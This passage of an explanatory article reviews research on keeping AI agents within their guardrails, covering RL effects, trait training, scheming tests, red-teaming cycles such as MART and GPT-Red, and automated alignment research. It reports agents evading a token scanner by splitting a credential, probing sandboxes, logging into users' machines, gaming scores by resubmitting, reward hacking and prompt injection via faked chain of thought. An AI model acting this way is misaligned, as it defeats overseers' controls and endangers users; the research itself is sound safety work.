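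Yang and colleagues report that search safety fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama, relative to the same models before RL. Their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. The 68.6% matches the RL-trained Qwen model's fall from 72.3 out of 100 without the trigger to 22.7 with it, so it measures the effect of the trigger, not of RL. The Qwen model that never had search training also scored only 37.0 with the trigger in a later comparison, so RL probably accounts for only part of the fall. Still, the RL-trained models scored below the originals in both model families, and GRPO did more harm than PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method that uses a second trained model to estimate how well an attempt should score. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because GRPO weights every token equally, which reinforces a search that copies the request along with everything else in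 a successful attempt.

To follow the change inside the models, they also averaged the models' internal states at the start of harmful searches and at the start of harmless ones, and took the difference as a direction from harmless to harmful. Over 200 steps, the models answered more questions correctly while their searches under the trigger became less safe. By the end, their internal states lay about 2.5 times as far along this direction as before RL. The direction already existed in the original models, so RL seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

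### A penalty that soon runs out of work

Yang and colleagues used the same direction to limit the damage. They trained again from the instruction-tuned models and changed the reward to

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\max(0,\ \hat h\cdot\hat d)$$

where $\hat d$ is the harmful direction and $\hat h$ is the internal state at the start of the search, both scaled to length 1. A frozen copy of the original model supplies $\hat h$, so the agent can't lower the penalty by changing how it represents a search. It has to write text that leads up to the search differently. The penalty strength $\lambda$ was 16, and the training questions were still all harmless.

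This signal is much less sparse than a yes-or-no judgment of violations. The penalty grows as a search gets closer to the harmful end of the scale, and even harmless searches can lean slightly that way, so attempts at the same question get different scores even when none is a violation. For the Qwen model, about 65% of searches drew a penalty during the first 25 steps, but fewer than 1% did by step 50. Yang and colleagues think the model may have learned to avoid penalized searches by then. The timing fits a training signal that shrinks as the model improves, with a quick gain followed by 150 steps in which almost no searches were penalized.

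But the penalty acted only on harmless questions, so its disappearance says little about how the model handles harmful ones. Yang and colleagues tested that with the trigger after 200 steps:

| Measure under the trigger | Qwen (7B), before search RL | Qwen (7B), after RL with the penalty | Llama (3B), before search RL | Llama (3B), after RL with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search safety | 37.0 | 39.7 | 22.5 | 24.8 |
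| Answer safety | 74.8 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Refusal | 75.3 | 74.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |

They describe this as restoring safety, and on most measures the models did return to roughly their level before search training. But that level was low. Under the trigger, search safety was still only about 40 out of 100 for Qwen and 25 for Llama. So a model can still make many harmful searches even when the penalty almost never fires by step 50.

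Two further runs help explain what the penalty did. In one, Yang and colleagues trained on 32,000 harmful examples with the penalty as the only reward. The model stopped searching or just searched for the word "query", which avoided the penalty but was useless. In the other, they replaced the harmful direction with a random one, and safety didn't recover. They take this as evidence that the particular direction matters, but the random direction never produced a penalty, so the run effectively had none. A better comparison would have used an irrelevant direction that penalised as many searches as the harmful one.

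Training is counted here in steps, but the size of a step varied within the study. Each step used 512 questions in the main GRPO runs and 32 in the penalty runs, a 16-fold difference. With five attempts per question, 200 steps with the penalty come to 32,000 attempts. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they didn't test tools other than search or attacks designed to get around the penalty. Each request was a single harmful sentence from a user. An agent that exceeds its authority on a harmless task is a different failure, although a reward that covers only the task could plausibly weaken the guardrail against it in the same way.

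### Training on conversations

The penalty targeted one habit with one tool. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether RL could improve a model's behaviour much more generally, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then generated realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user wants to push new firmware to 620 warehouse robots, most of them in the middle of a job, because a director would like brighter lights for a VIP tour. A good answer finds the least risky way to do it and sets conditions for aborting.

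Each conversation came with criteria for the grader. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of an ordinary RL mix with these conversations and trained for 200 steps. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the ordinary mix. On new conversations of the same kind, the average trait score was 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline.

They then ran both models on 53 evaluations that other people had built or that OpenAI already used, covering deception, cheating on tasks, harmful advice and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44, by a statistically significant margin on 30. It did significantly worse on three. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

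Two control runs make it more likely that the trait reward was responsible. In one, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the trait reward. In the other, they used only conversations about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding problems that can only be passed by cheating, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where a higher score means less cheating.

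That is a lot of transfer for a small amount of data. If it held for agents, a developer wouldn't need to foresee every kind of public post or unauthorised login. But the trait conversations contained no training in good behaviour with tools. They did cover two of the traits closest to an agent's guardrail: reaching a goal without quietly breaking the rules or authority limits that make the task legitimate, and taking initiative only within one's role. However, the team's own evaluation directly tested only seven traits, and these two weren't among them.

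### What happens on tests of covert action

Some of the 53 evaluations test how models act. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI presented a set of these tests in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They check for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, as a sign of scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to comply. Deliberative alignment, the method in the title, uses supervised examples and RL to train a model to reason through a written safety specification before it answers. It is meant to teach both the rules and the habit of consulting them. Trait training instead rewards good behaviour across many situations and relies on the model to extend it to new ones.

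The table compares the trait-trained model with its baseline at the end of the run, on two sets of tests from the Apollo study and on the impossible coding problems. The last column gives the change in score on cases where neither model refused.

| Test | Misaligned cases, baseline | Misaligned cases, trait RL | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait RL | Change without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
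| Anti-scheming | 68.0% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deceptive tool use | 91.3% | 67.8% | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Impossible coding | 49.7% | 47.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |

Misbehaviour fell sharply on the first two tests but remained common. Unlike very rare failures, these can't be explained by a lack of training signal. If an agent misbehaves 39.4% of the time, about 98% of groups of eight attempts contain both good and bad ones, so RL on these tasks would have plenty of signal. The failures remain because what the model learned from conversations carries over only partly to tasks it never practised.

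Refusals seem to account for much of the progress on scheming. Where neither model refused, the anti-scheming score barely moved, from 0.549 to 0.551. If so, the model learned to decline tasks that invite covert action more often, but got little better at doing them honestly. That isn't necessarily bad, because stopping is often the right response to such tasks. The measures also disagree in places. On the impossible coding problems, the share of misaligned cases hardly changed, while the score without refusals more than doubled, from 0.145 to 0.364. Whether a team finds progress can therefore depend on how it scores the test.

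Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that refusals don't explain their wider results, because the trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when they excluded refusals, with an average gain of 0.110. Seven of those 20 are their own trait evaluations, which closely resemble the training data. The average gain on the other 13 is about 0.06, which supports their argument but is roughly half as large. In everyday chats, refusals nearly doubled, from 1.5% to 2.7%.

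The team also considered evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If training had mainly taught the model to spot tests, its gains should vanish on ordinary conversations. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real ChatGPT traffic, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. Its average gain on those 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test, or real conversations may have left less to improve. Jagadeesh and colleagues say only that their result makes it less plausible that the gains come purely from recognizing tests, which seems right.

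Jagadeesh and colleagues report the amount of training as 200 RL steps and a 5% share of the data. These figures don't give the number of practice attempts. With batches of 256 attempts, as in the example above, 5% would be about 13 attempts per step and 2,560 over the whole run. Frontier developers may well use far larger batches. The comparison also can't show what a 1% or 20% share would have done, or whether another 200 steps would have lowered the scheming rate further. The researchers also found some resistance to later harmful training, but they call for tests with longer fine-tuning runs, stronger attacks and other model families before anyone relies on it.

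### Reading about good behaviour before RL

RL can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time, so a developer might try to change how the model behaves before RL begins. One way to try this is midtraining, which comes after pre-training and before the later training stages, and teaches the model from a selected body of text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether midtraining on stories about well-behaved AI systems makes a model behave well.

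OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained the first on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems face a temptation and choose the right action, and the second on the same number in which they choose the wrong one. The third was trained on neither set. The documents were imitation news reports, textbook chapters, film plots and similar texts. They came from earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who had found that training on such documents shifts a model's behaviour towards what they depict. All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

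On multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of situation, the versions ranked in the expected order, and the one trained on documents about good behaviour scored best. The differences between versions were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and smaller still on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less like the training documents.

In conversations, the order mostly disappeared. The version trained on texts about good behaviour and the version trained on texts about bad behaviour scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. The version trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, while the one trained on good examples did better in a scenario where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. OpenAI suggests that training on texts about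 the subject, whether the behaviour in them is good or bad, may make a model more alert to it and help it learn good habits faster during RL. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and OpenAI says it has no good explanation.

The three versions didn't differ significantly on average across the agent tasks, which included some of the Apollo tests and impossible coding problems. The version trained on good examples did best on tests for collusion with other agents and falsified logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. A developer who ran only the log test could therefore have reported a success.

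The later RL mattered more than the reading. On every conversation test except blackmail, all three versions behaved better as RL went on, even though the reward covered only mathematics, code and reasoning. Yang and colleagues found the opposite with their search reward. The results don't contradict each other, because the two teams trained different models, used different tasks and measured different behaviour. They suggest that a developer can't assume RL without a safety reward will be harmless or harmful, and has to measure how well the guardrail holds during the run.

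OpenAI counted documents and tokens, which can't usefully be converted into RL steps because training on a story about an AI system that reports a security hole doesn't involve attempting a task. The researchers tried only one amount of text, 340 million tokens, and say it may have been too little. They didn't try placing the documents earlier in pre-training, mixing them with other material, or following them with safety training. They also didn't check whether training on the documents made the models more aware of being tested.

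Some of those choices may matter a great deal. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their own model spec, the developer's written account of how the model should behave, before ordinary alignment fine-tuning. The paper reports that this substantially reduced misbehaviour in agents, and that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which spec their documents described. These documents covered the rules for the model itself, whereas OpenAI's described other, mostly fictional systems. Li and colleagues also went on to train their models to practise the behaviour the documents described, a step OpenAI's experiment deliberately omitted.

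## Repeating the cycle of testing, finding failures and retraining

A training run can correct only the failures that its tasks bring out, so developers stop training, test the agent in new situations and train it again on the failures they find.

### From a failure to a retest

The agent in the posting task has to keep its results on an internal channel. After a first training run, testers look for violations. They can build tasks that tempt or trick the agent, or let a few colleagues use it while a monitor reads the trajectories. Suppose they find 60 trajectories in which results left the company.

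Those 60 won't all need the same training. Perhaps the grader was wrong about ten of them, because the outside address belonged to a colleague. In another 15, the agent obeyed an instruction that someone had planted in a file. In the other 35, it overstepped on its own, 20 times by emailing a collaborator at another firm and 15 times by leaving behind a script that would upload the results overnight. Training on the ten false alarms would make the agent more likely to refuse legitimate work, so the developers correct the grader and leave those ten out of the training.

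Next they decide which failures to train on and which to keep for testing. If they train on half of the emails and test on the other half, a good result shows that the agent has learned not to email outsiders. If they train on all the emails and test on the scripts, a good result suggests that it has learned something closer to the rule itself. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI using both kinds of split with attacks on its models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the entire area of agentic coding.

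The developers then train the agent on the new tasks alongside old ones and ordinary work, so that it doesn't unlearn either. They test it on the failures they held back, on harmless tasks, and on the failures from earlier rounds, since a fix for emails may have brought back the public posts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes regression tests of this kind for jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

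### Llama 2 and MART

Meta did much of this by hand when it built the chat version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. It trained successive versions with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model that has learned which answers people prefer does the grading. Ge and colleagues, also at Meta, report that more than 350 people took part in red-teaming, the deliberate search for a system's failures, and gathered 14 batches of prompts over several months. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that toxic output from the largest model fell from 24.60% before fine-tuning to 0.01% in the chat version.

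We can't tell from that figure what each round contributed, because it compares the finished chat model with one that had only been through pre-training. The toxicity test also detected almost no failures in the chat model, but when Ge and colleagues gave the same model prompts that people had written to provoke unsafe answers, human raters still found violations in 4.2% of its responses.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) followed the same recipe for supervised fine-tuning and tracked both violations and false refusals. Meta's 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety examples than its 70-billion-parameter models to reach comparable safety. The amount of retraining needed may therefore vary between models.

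Ge and colleagues built MART, short for multi-round automatic red-teaming, to hand most of the attacking to a model. They started with about 1,700 hand-written prompts and a LLaMA model of 65 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. Its violation rate changed as follows over four rounds, in per cent:

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
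|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts of the same kind as the hand-written ones | 31.38 | 15.43 | 10.11 | 5.85 | 4.79 |
| Harmful prompts from an Anthropic dataset | 26.73 | 15.05 | 9.99 | 7.31 | 6.92 |
| New prompts from the attacking model | – | 29.74 | 31.89 | 20.33 | 10.21 |

On the first test, round 1 removed about half of the violations, and round 4 removed less than a fifth of those that remained. In round 2, results on the two fixed tests improved, but the attacking model's new prompts succeeded slightly more often because the attacker had been learning too. A developer who reran only the fixed tests would have missed this increase.

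Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because only about one in ten of the attacker's prompts still drew a violation from the target, too few for another round of training. They suspected that further progress would need other kinds of attack or human testers. Training therefore ended at least as much because the attacker was limited as because the target was safe.

The 84.7% drop that Ge and colleagues report on the first test also depends on the scorer. The same scoring model had selected the training examples, so the target model may have learned to produce responses that this particular model scores well. Human raters put the violation rate on those prompts at 17.2% before MART and 8.0% after it, a drop of a little over half.

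The type of attack also mattered. Ge and colleagues tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a technique that adds optimised strings of odd text to harmful prompts. In round 1 these strings caused more violations than any other method, but one round of fine-tuning made them much less effective. Training on them also did little to protect the model from attacks in ordinary language, probably because it had learned to spot the strings themselves.

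### What a hidden remainder does to the numbers

A simple formula shows how extra rounds can help a great deal at first and then almost stop helping. Let $r_0$ be the violation rate before the first round, $b$ the part of that rate that comes from failures the tests never reach, and $f$ the share of the reachable failures that each round removes. After $k$ rounds the violation rate is

$$r_k=b+(r_0-b)(1-f)^k$$

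This is an illustration with invented values, and nobody should plan a training programme from it. With $r_0=10\%$ and $f=0.6$, it gives:

| Rounds | True rate if $b=0$ | True rate if $b=0.5\%$ | Rate the tests show if $b=0.5\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.64% | 1.11% | 0.61% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.60% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.50% | 0.001% |

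If the tests can reach every failure, five rounds bring the failure rate down to about 0.1%. With a hidden failure rate of 0.5% that the tests never reach, the total after five rounds is about 0.6%, and another five rounds remove only a tenth of a percentage point. The developer would measure about 0.1% after five rounds in both cases, because the tests don't trigger the hidden failures.

At that point, a new kind of test helps more than another round with the old ones. Suppose that after round 5 the testers find a way to trigger half of the hidden failures. The measured rate rises from 0.10% to 0.35% because the tests now catch failures they used to miss. Training can then work on those failures, and two more rounds bring the true rate down to 0.31%, compared with 0.52% if the testers had kept using only the old tests.

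MART's results have roughly this shape. On the Anthropic prompts, the formula with $f=0.55$ and $b=6\%$ comes within 0.6 percentage points of the measured rate in every round. With $b=0$, no constant $f$ stays within two points. Here $b$ would represent failures that a separate test triggered but the attacking model never did. But four rounds aren't many, and a falling $f$ would flatten the curve in the same way. One reason to expect $f$ to fall is that Ge and colleagues had fewer successful attacks to learn from in each successive round. Another is that RL in particular gets less signal as violations become rare.

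### GPT-Red and successive OpenAI models

*PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, reports that teams now commonly pair an automated attacker with adversarial training. The attacker finds planted instructions that the model obeys, and the developer trains the model on them until it ignores them and finishes the user's task. MART's attacker learned by imitating its own successful prompts, whereas many current attackers learn through RL. These RL-trained attackers tend to repeat themselves, so recent methods reward differences in wording.

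OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published example. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power to train it as OpenAI uses for the RL stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Each training iteration begins with an ordinary agent task, such as making slides from downloaded reports, and one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one of the reports. The attacker gets a goal, such as making the agent send an API key to an outside address. It writes text, tries it on the defending model, and revises it based on the response.

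When the attacker submits its final version, automatic checks reject it if it changes anything a real outsider couldn't reach. Otherwise, the defender encounters the planted text while working on its task. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the text asks, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes its original task. RL then updates both models.

Early in training, the attacker wrote crude lines telling the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later it discovered how to fake the defender's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The imitation is close enough that the defender treats a planted conclusion as its own. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), one of the researchers compares this to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already verified it.

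GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, even after OpenAI had given it substantial training against attempts to override its instructions. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, though many other things changed between the two models. GPT-5.1's result is a good example of a weakness that remains after training because testing hasn't found it. More rounds on the old attacks would probably not have fixed it, because none of them resembled the new kind the attacker discovered.

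Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses because, with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They also kept training the defenders. In a smaller experiment, defenders that faced a learning attacker improved faster on held-out tests and ended up more robust than defenders that faced a fixed one.

OpenAI has also repeated this cycle across product generations. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI has used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2, though the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), starts the series at GPT-5.3. In the latest published step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, resistance to planted instructions (which OpenAI calls indirect prompt injection) rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

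OpenAI attributes this to scaling up the GPT-Red approach. That is plausible, but Astra and Sol both had such training and differ in many other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of one more round. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also notes that Sol's 3.77% applies to OpenAI's test environments and isn't the probability of a real breach.

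An attacker can usually try more than once. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that a failure rate near 3.8% lets a sizeable number of attacks through over hundreds of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 98% chance of getting past Sol at least once, and about a 19% chance of getting past Astra. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of getting past Astra would be 88%.

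Averages also depend heavily on which attacks they include. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for a 2025 competition, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. But on the attacks, datasets and areas that Wallace and colleagues had held back because they were hard or unfamiliar, its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the shortfall comes from ambiguous cases and grading errors, which made it impossible for any model to score 100% on some of these tests.

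In a copy of that competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of the gap comes from GPT-Red's ability to test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to submit a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could experiment. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider, and OpenAI plans to keep using human red-teamers too. OpenAI reports that the training didn't reduce GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities, and that the model's robustness doesn't come from refusing legitimate requests.

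All of these figures concern outside attackers. OpenAI tested the agent's own misbehaviour separately, in its alignment tests, and found a much smaller change. Astra drew about half as many serious flags as Sol, compared with an 18-fold drop in successful injections, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. Still, outside attacks are easier to work on through repeated testing and retraining, because an attacking model can produce them in bulk and each attack can be checked against the goal the model was given. To find new kinds of overreach, someone has to build a situation in which the agent oversteps on its own while doing legitimate work.

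### Automating the search for a training method

Finding failures is only half of a round. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, handed the other half to agents as well: working out how to retrain. The work came from Anthropic's fellows programme. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks can measure:

- sycophancy, meaning that the model gives in to a user's mistaken belief
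- compliance with jailbreaks
- obedience to planted instructions
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a proxy for the goal
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total, and the winning method for each failure was the best of about 150.

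Each of those 150 attempts is a separate try at a single round in MART's sense, because each starts from the original target model and the training doesn't accumulate. The agents do, though, carry over what they learn about which methods work.

Chen and colleagues scored each benchmark by the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

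A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, so a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero.

For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models at least 1.8 times larger, and for almost every failure they also appeared in open-ended conversations with an auditing model. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result didn't generalise, which fits the lesson from MART and GPT-Red that variety in the tests matters more than repetition.

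However, some of the held-out tests were fairly similar to the originals. For power seeking, the agents worked on text adventure games, and the held-out benchmark was other games from the same collection. The full system also left most of the gap open in at least one case, closing 23.3% and 29.4% of it in two comparison runs on sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues are right not to treat this as a direct comparison. It shows that agents can cheaply try many methods, at about $4 an hour each, but gives little evidence of what a researcher with the same budget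 for experiments would have achieved.

The winning methods improved safety but lowered the models' scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, for all ten failures. For five of them, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues had a check to reject methods that damaged a model's capabilities, but it used so few test questions that it could only catch drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. If an agent's guardrail is an instruction, making the agent deceive less but follow instructions less reliably isn't an obvious improvement.

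Repeated scoring also gives whoever is doing the search an incentive to cheat. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same approach to try for a luckier score. None of these became a reported result, but a human team that reruns an evaluation until the number looks good is doing much the same thing.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had received some initial alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version it produced scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the model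 would do elsewhere.

### Lessons in the prompt

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the weights were reset between attempts, but knowledge carried over. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes a method, EPO-Safe, that never changes the weights. In each round, a model attempts a task three times and is told only which steps triggered a danger warning. It then writes a possible explanation of what went wrong, which goes into its prompt for the next round. The main experiment lasted three rounds, for a total of nine attempts.

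The tasks were small grid puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. In one, the agent had to get past a box to reach its goal, and the quickest route pushed the box into a corner, where it couldn't be retrieved. After a few warnings, the model wrote that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous, and took a slightly longer route. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the last round was zero in all five puzzles. Safe behaviour usually appeared within one or two rounds. Gallego says ordinary RL would need thousands of updates for this, but he didn't run that comparison.

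The cycle can also make things worse. In a puzzle about a boat race, Claude circled the track in the right direction by default and scored 20 on the hidden measure. Gallego then let the model reflect on the visible reward without the danger warnings. After three rounds its median score was −10, because its reflections had led it to exploit the reward.

In the puzzle closest to an agent's guardrail, taking a shortcut loses the agent visible points only when a supervisor is present. The safe route scores 41. Gallego writes that both of his models reached 41, but his results table gives Claude a median of 25, with scores from 17 to 41. This puzzle was also the most sensitive to false alarms. When at least a fifth of harmless steps set off a warning, the hidden score fell by 59%. Across all five puzzles, the average loss was 15% even when half of the harmless steps were flagged. The simulated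 monitor never missed a dangerous step, which can't be guaranteed with a real monitor.

Written lessons have a practical advantage over weights because a person can read them and correct a wrong one. But they protect an agent only while it keeps acting on them, and one problem at OpenAI was that agents stopped doing so during long tasks.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Chen and colleagues point out that their approach depends on quick tests. Some failures appear only after hours or days of agent work, and each new observation requires another long run. The model that spent an hour looking for a way out and then posted its results publicly failed in this way. OpenAI had built it to work alone for very long periods, and the company's existing tests hadn't caught the behaviour before staff began using it.

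OpenAI describes a second incident from the same period. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while the program was running. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get round the scanner. Each step might look acceptable on its own, so a test that checks actions one at a time would probably pass them all.

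OpenAI paused access and went through nearly a full round of this cycle. It turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. According to OpenAI, the model then stayed aligned for longer, and improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. The second result suggests that tests built from incidents can track how a model behaves in use. OpenAI gives no violation rates for either claim.

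OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user. To check the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. But the replay tested the monitoring system, so it can't show how much the retraining achieved by itself. A clean replay is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour when a situation is rerun.

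OpenAI gives three examples of what the safeguards missed. In one, the model started a second coding agent with an unnecessary option that loosens its restrictions. In another, after a resource disappeared, it began logging into its user's other machines. It also tried to get into other employees' machines without a good reason, but failed. In the third, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

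"Low severity" fairly describes the damage but fits the behaviour less well, at least in the last two examples, where the outcome was mild partly because the attempts failed. The same was true of the earlier models that looked for a way out of the sandbox and didn't find one. A developer who sorts failures by outcome might leave such cases out of the next round of training, even though a more capable successor could succeed in the same attempts.

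OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The same day, it traced the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. The break-in had happened in a different setting from the internal deployment that OpenAI had just repaired.

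## Telling whether the behaviour is gone or only absent from the tests

Suppose the agent in the posting task published its results in 10% of test runs before several rounds of retraining, and in 0.1% afterwards. The training may have worked. But the tests could also show 0.1% if the agent still breaks the rule in situations they don't reproduce, or in ways the grader no longer notices. There are four main ways this can happen:

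- The fix covers only scenarios like the ones in training. The agent has stopped uploading to public sites but still leaves behind scripts that will do so overnight.
- The behaviour depends on a context the tests lack, such as a certain phrase in the instructions or a run that lasts several hours.
- The agent recognises a test and follows the rule for that reason.
- The agent has stopped stating its intent in its reasoning, where the grader looks for it.

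Tests that leave out a rare context can miss most of an agent's violations. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of test tasks, but in 25% of tasks in a context the tests never include. If that context occurs in 2% of real tasks, the tests miss violations in 0.5% of all real tasks, five times the rate they measured.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent that has merely overfitted to its tests and one that behaves well in them strategically look the same within the evaluation. More varied training would probably help the first agent, but it might only teach the second to recognise more kinds of test.

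### Safety training that works only where it was applied

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a fix that was too narrow. During RL, models learned to collect the reward on coding tasks without doing the work, and then began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. Safety training on chat-style prompts made them behave well in chats, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

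One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is allowed on these tasks. The model may still learn to cheat, but it has less reason to learn that it is a system that defies its developers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the Anthropic team found this substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether inoculation prompting and two other remedies remove such behaviour or hide it.

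Researchers had already found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can become hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. In a later study, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such code and tried to limit this effect, for example by mixing ordinary helpful conversations into the training or adding them afterwards. They then asked the models questions such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue resembling the training data. In most runs, the cue was a harmless instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. Some models had been trained on requests that described the insecure code as teaching material, and for those models the cue was a note that the answer was for a class.

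| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

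Reducing the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data from 90% to 20% lowered the rate with the cue surprisingly little, by less than three percentage points, and in both cases the model's answers to ordinary questions suggested that nothing was wrong. Training on good conversations afterwards worked much better, leaving a rate of 0.41% with the cue. That is still about ten times the rate without the cue, but it amounts to only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three trained models).

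The cue can also be a topic. After training on data that was 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip.

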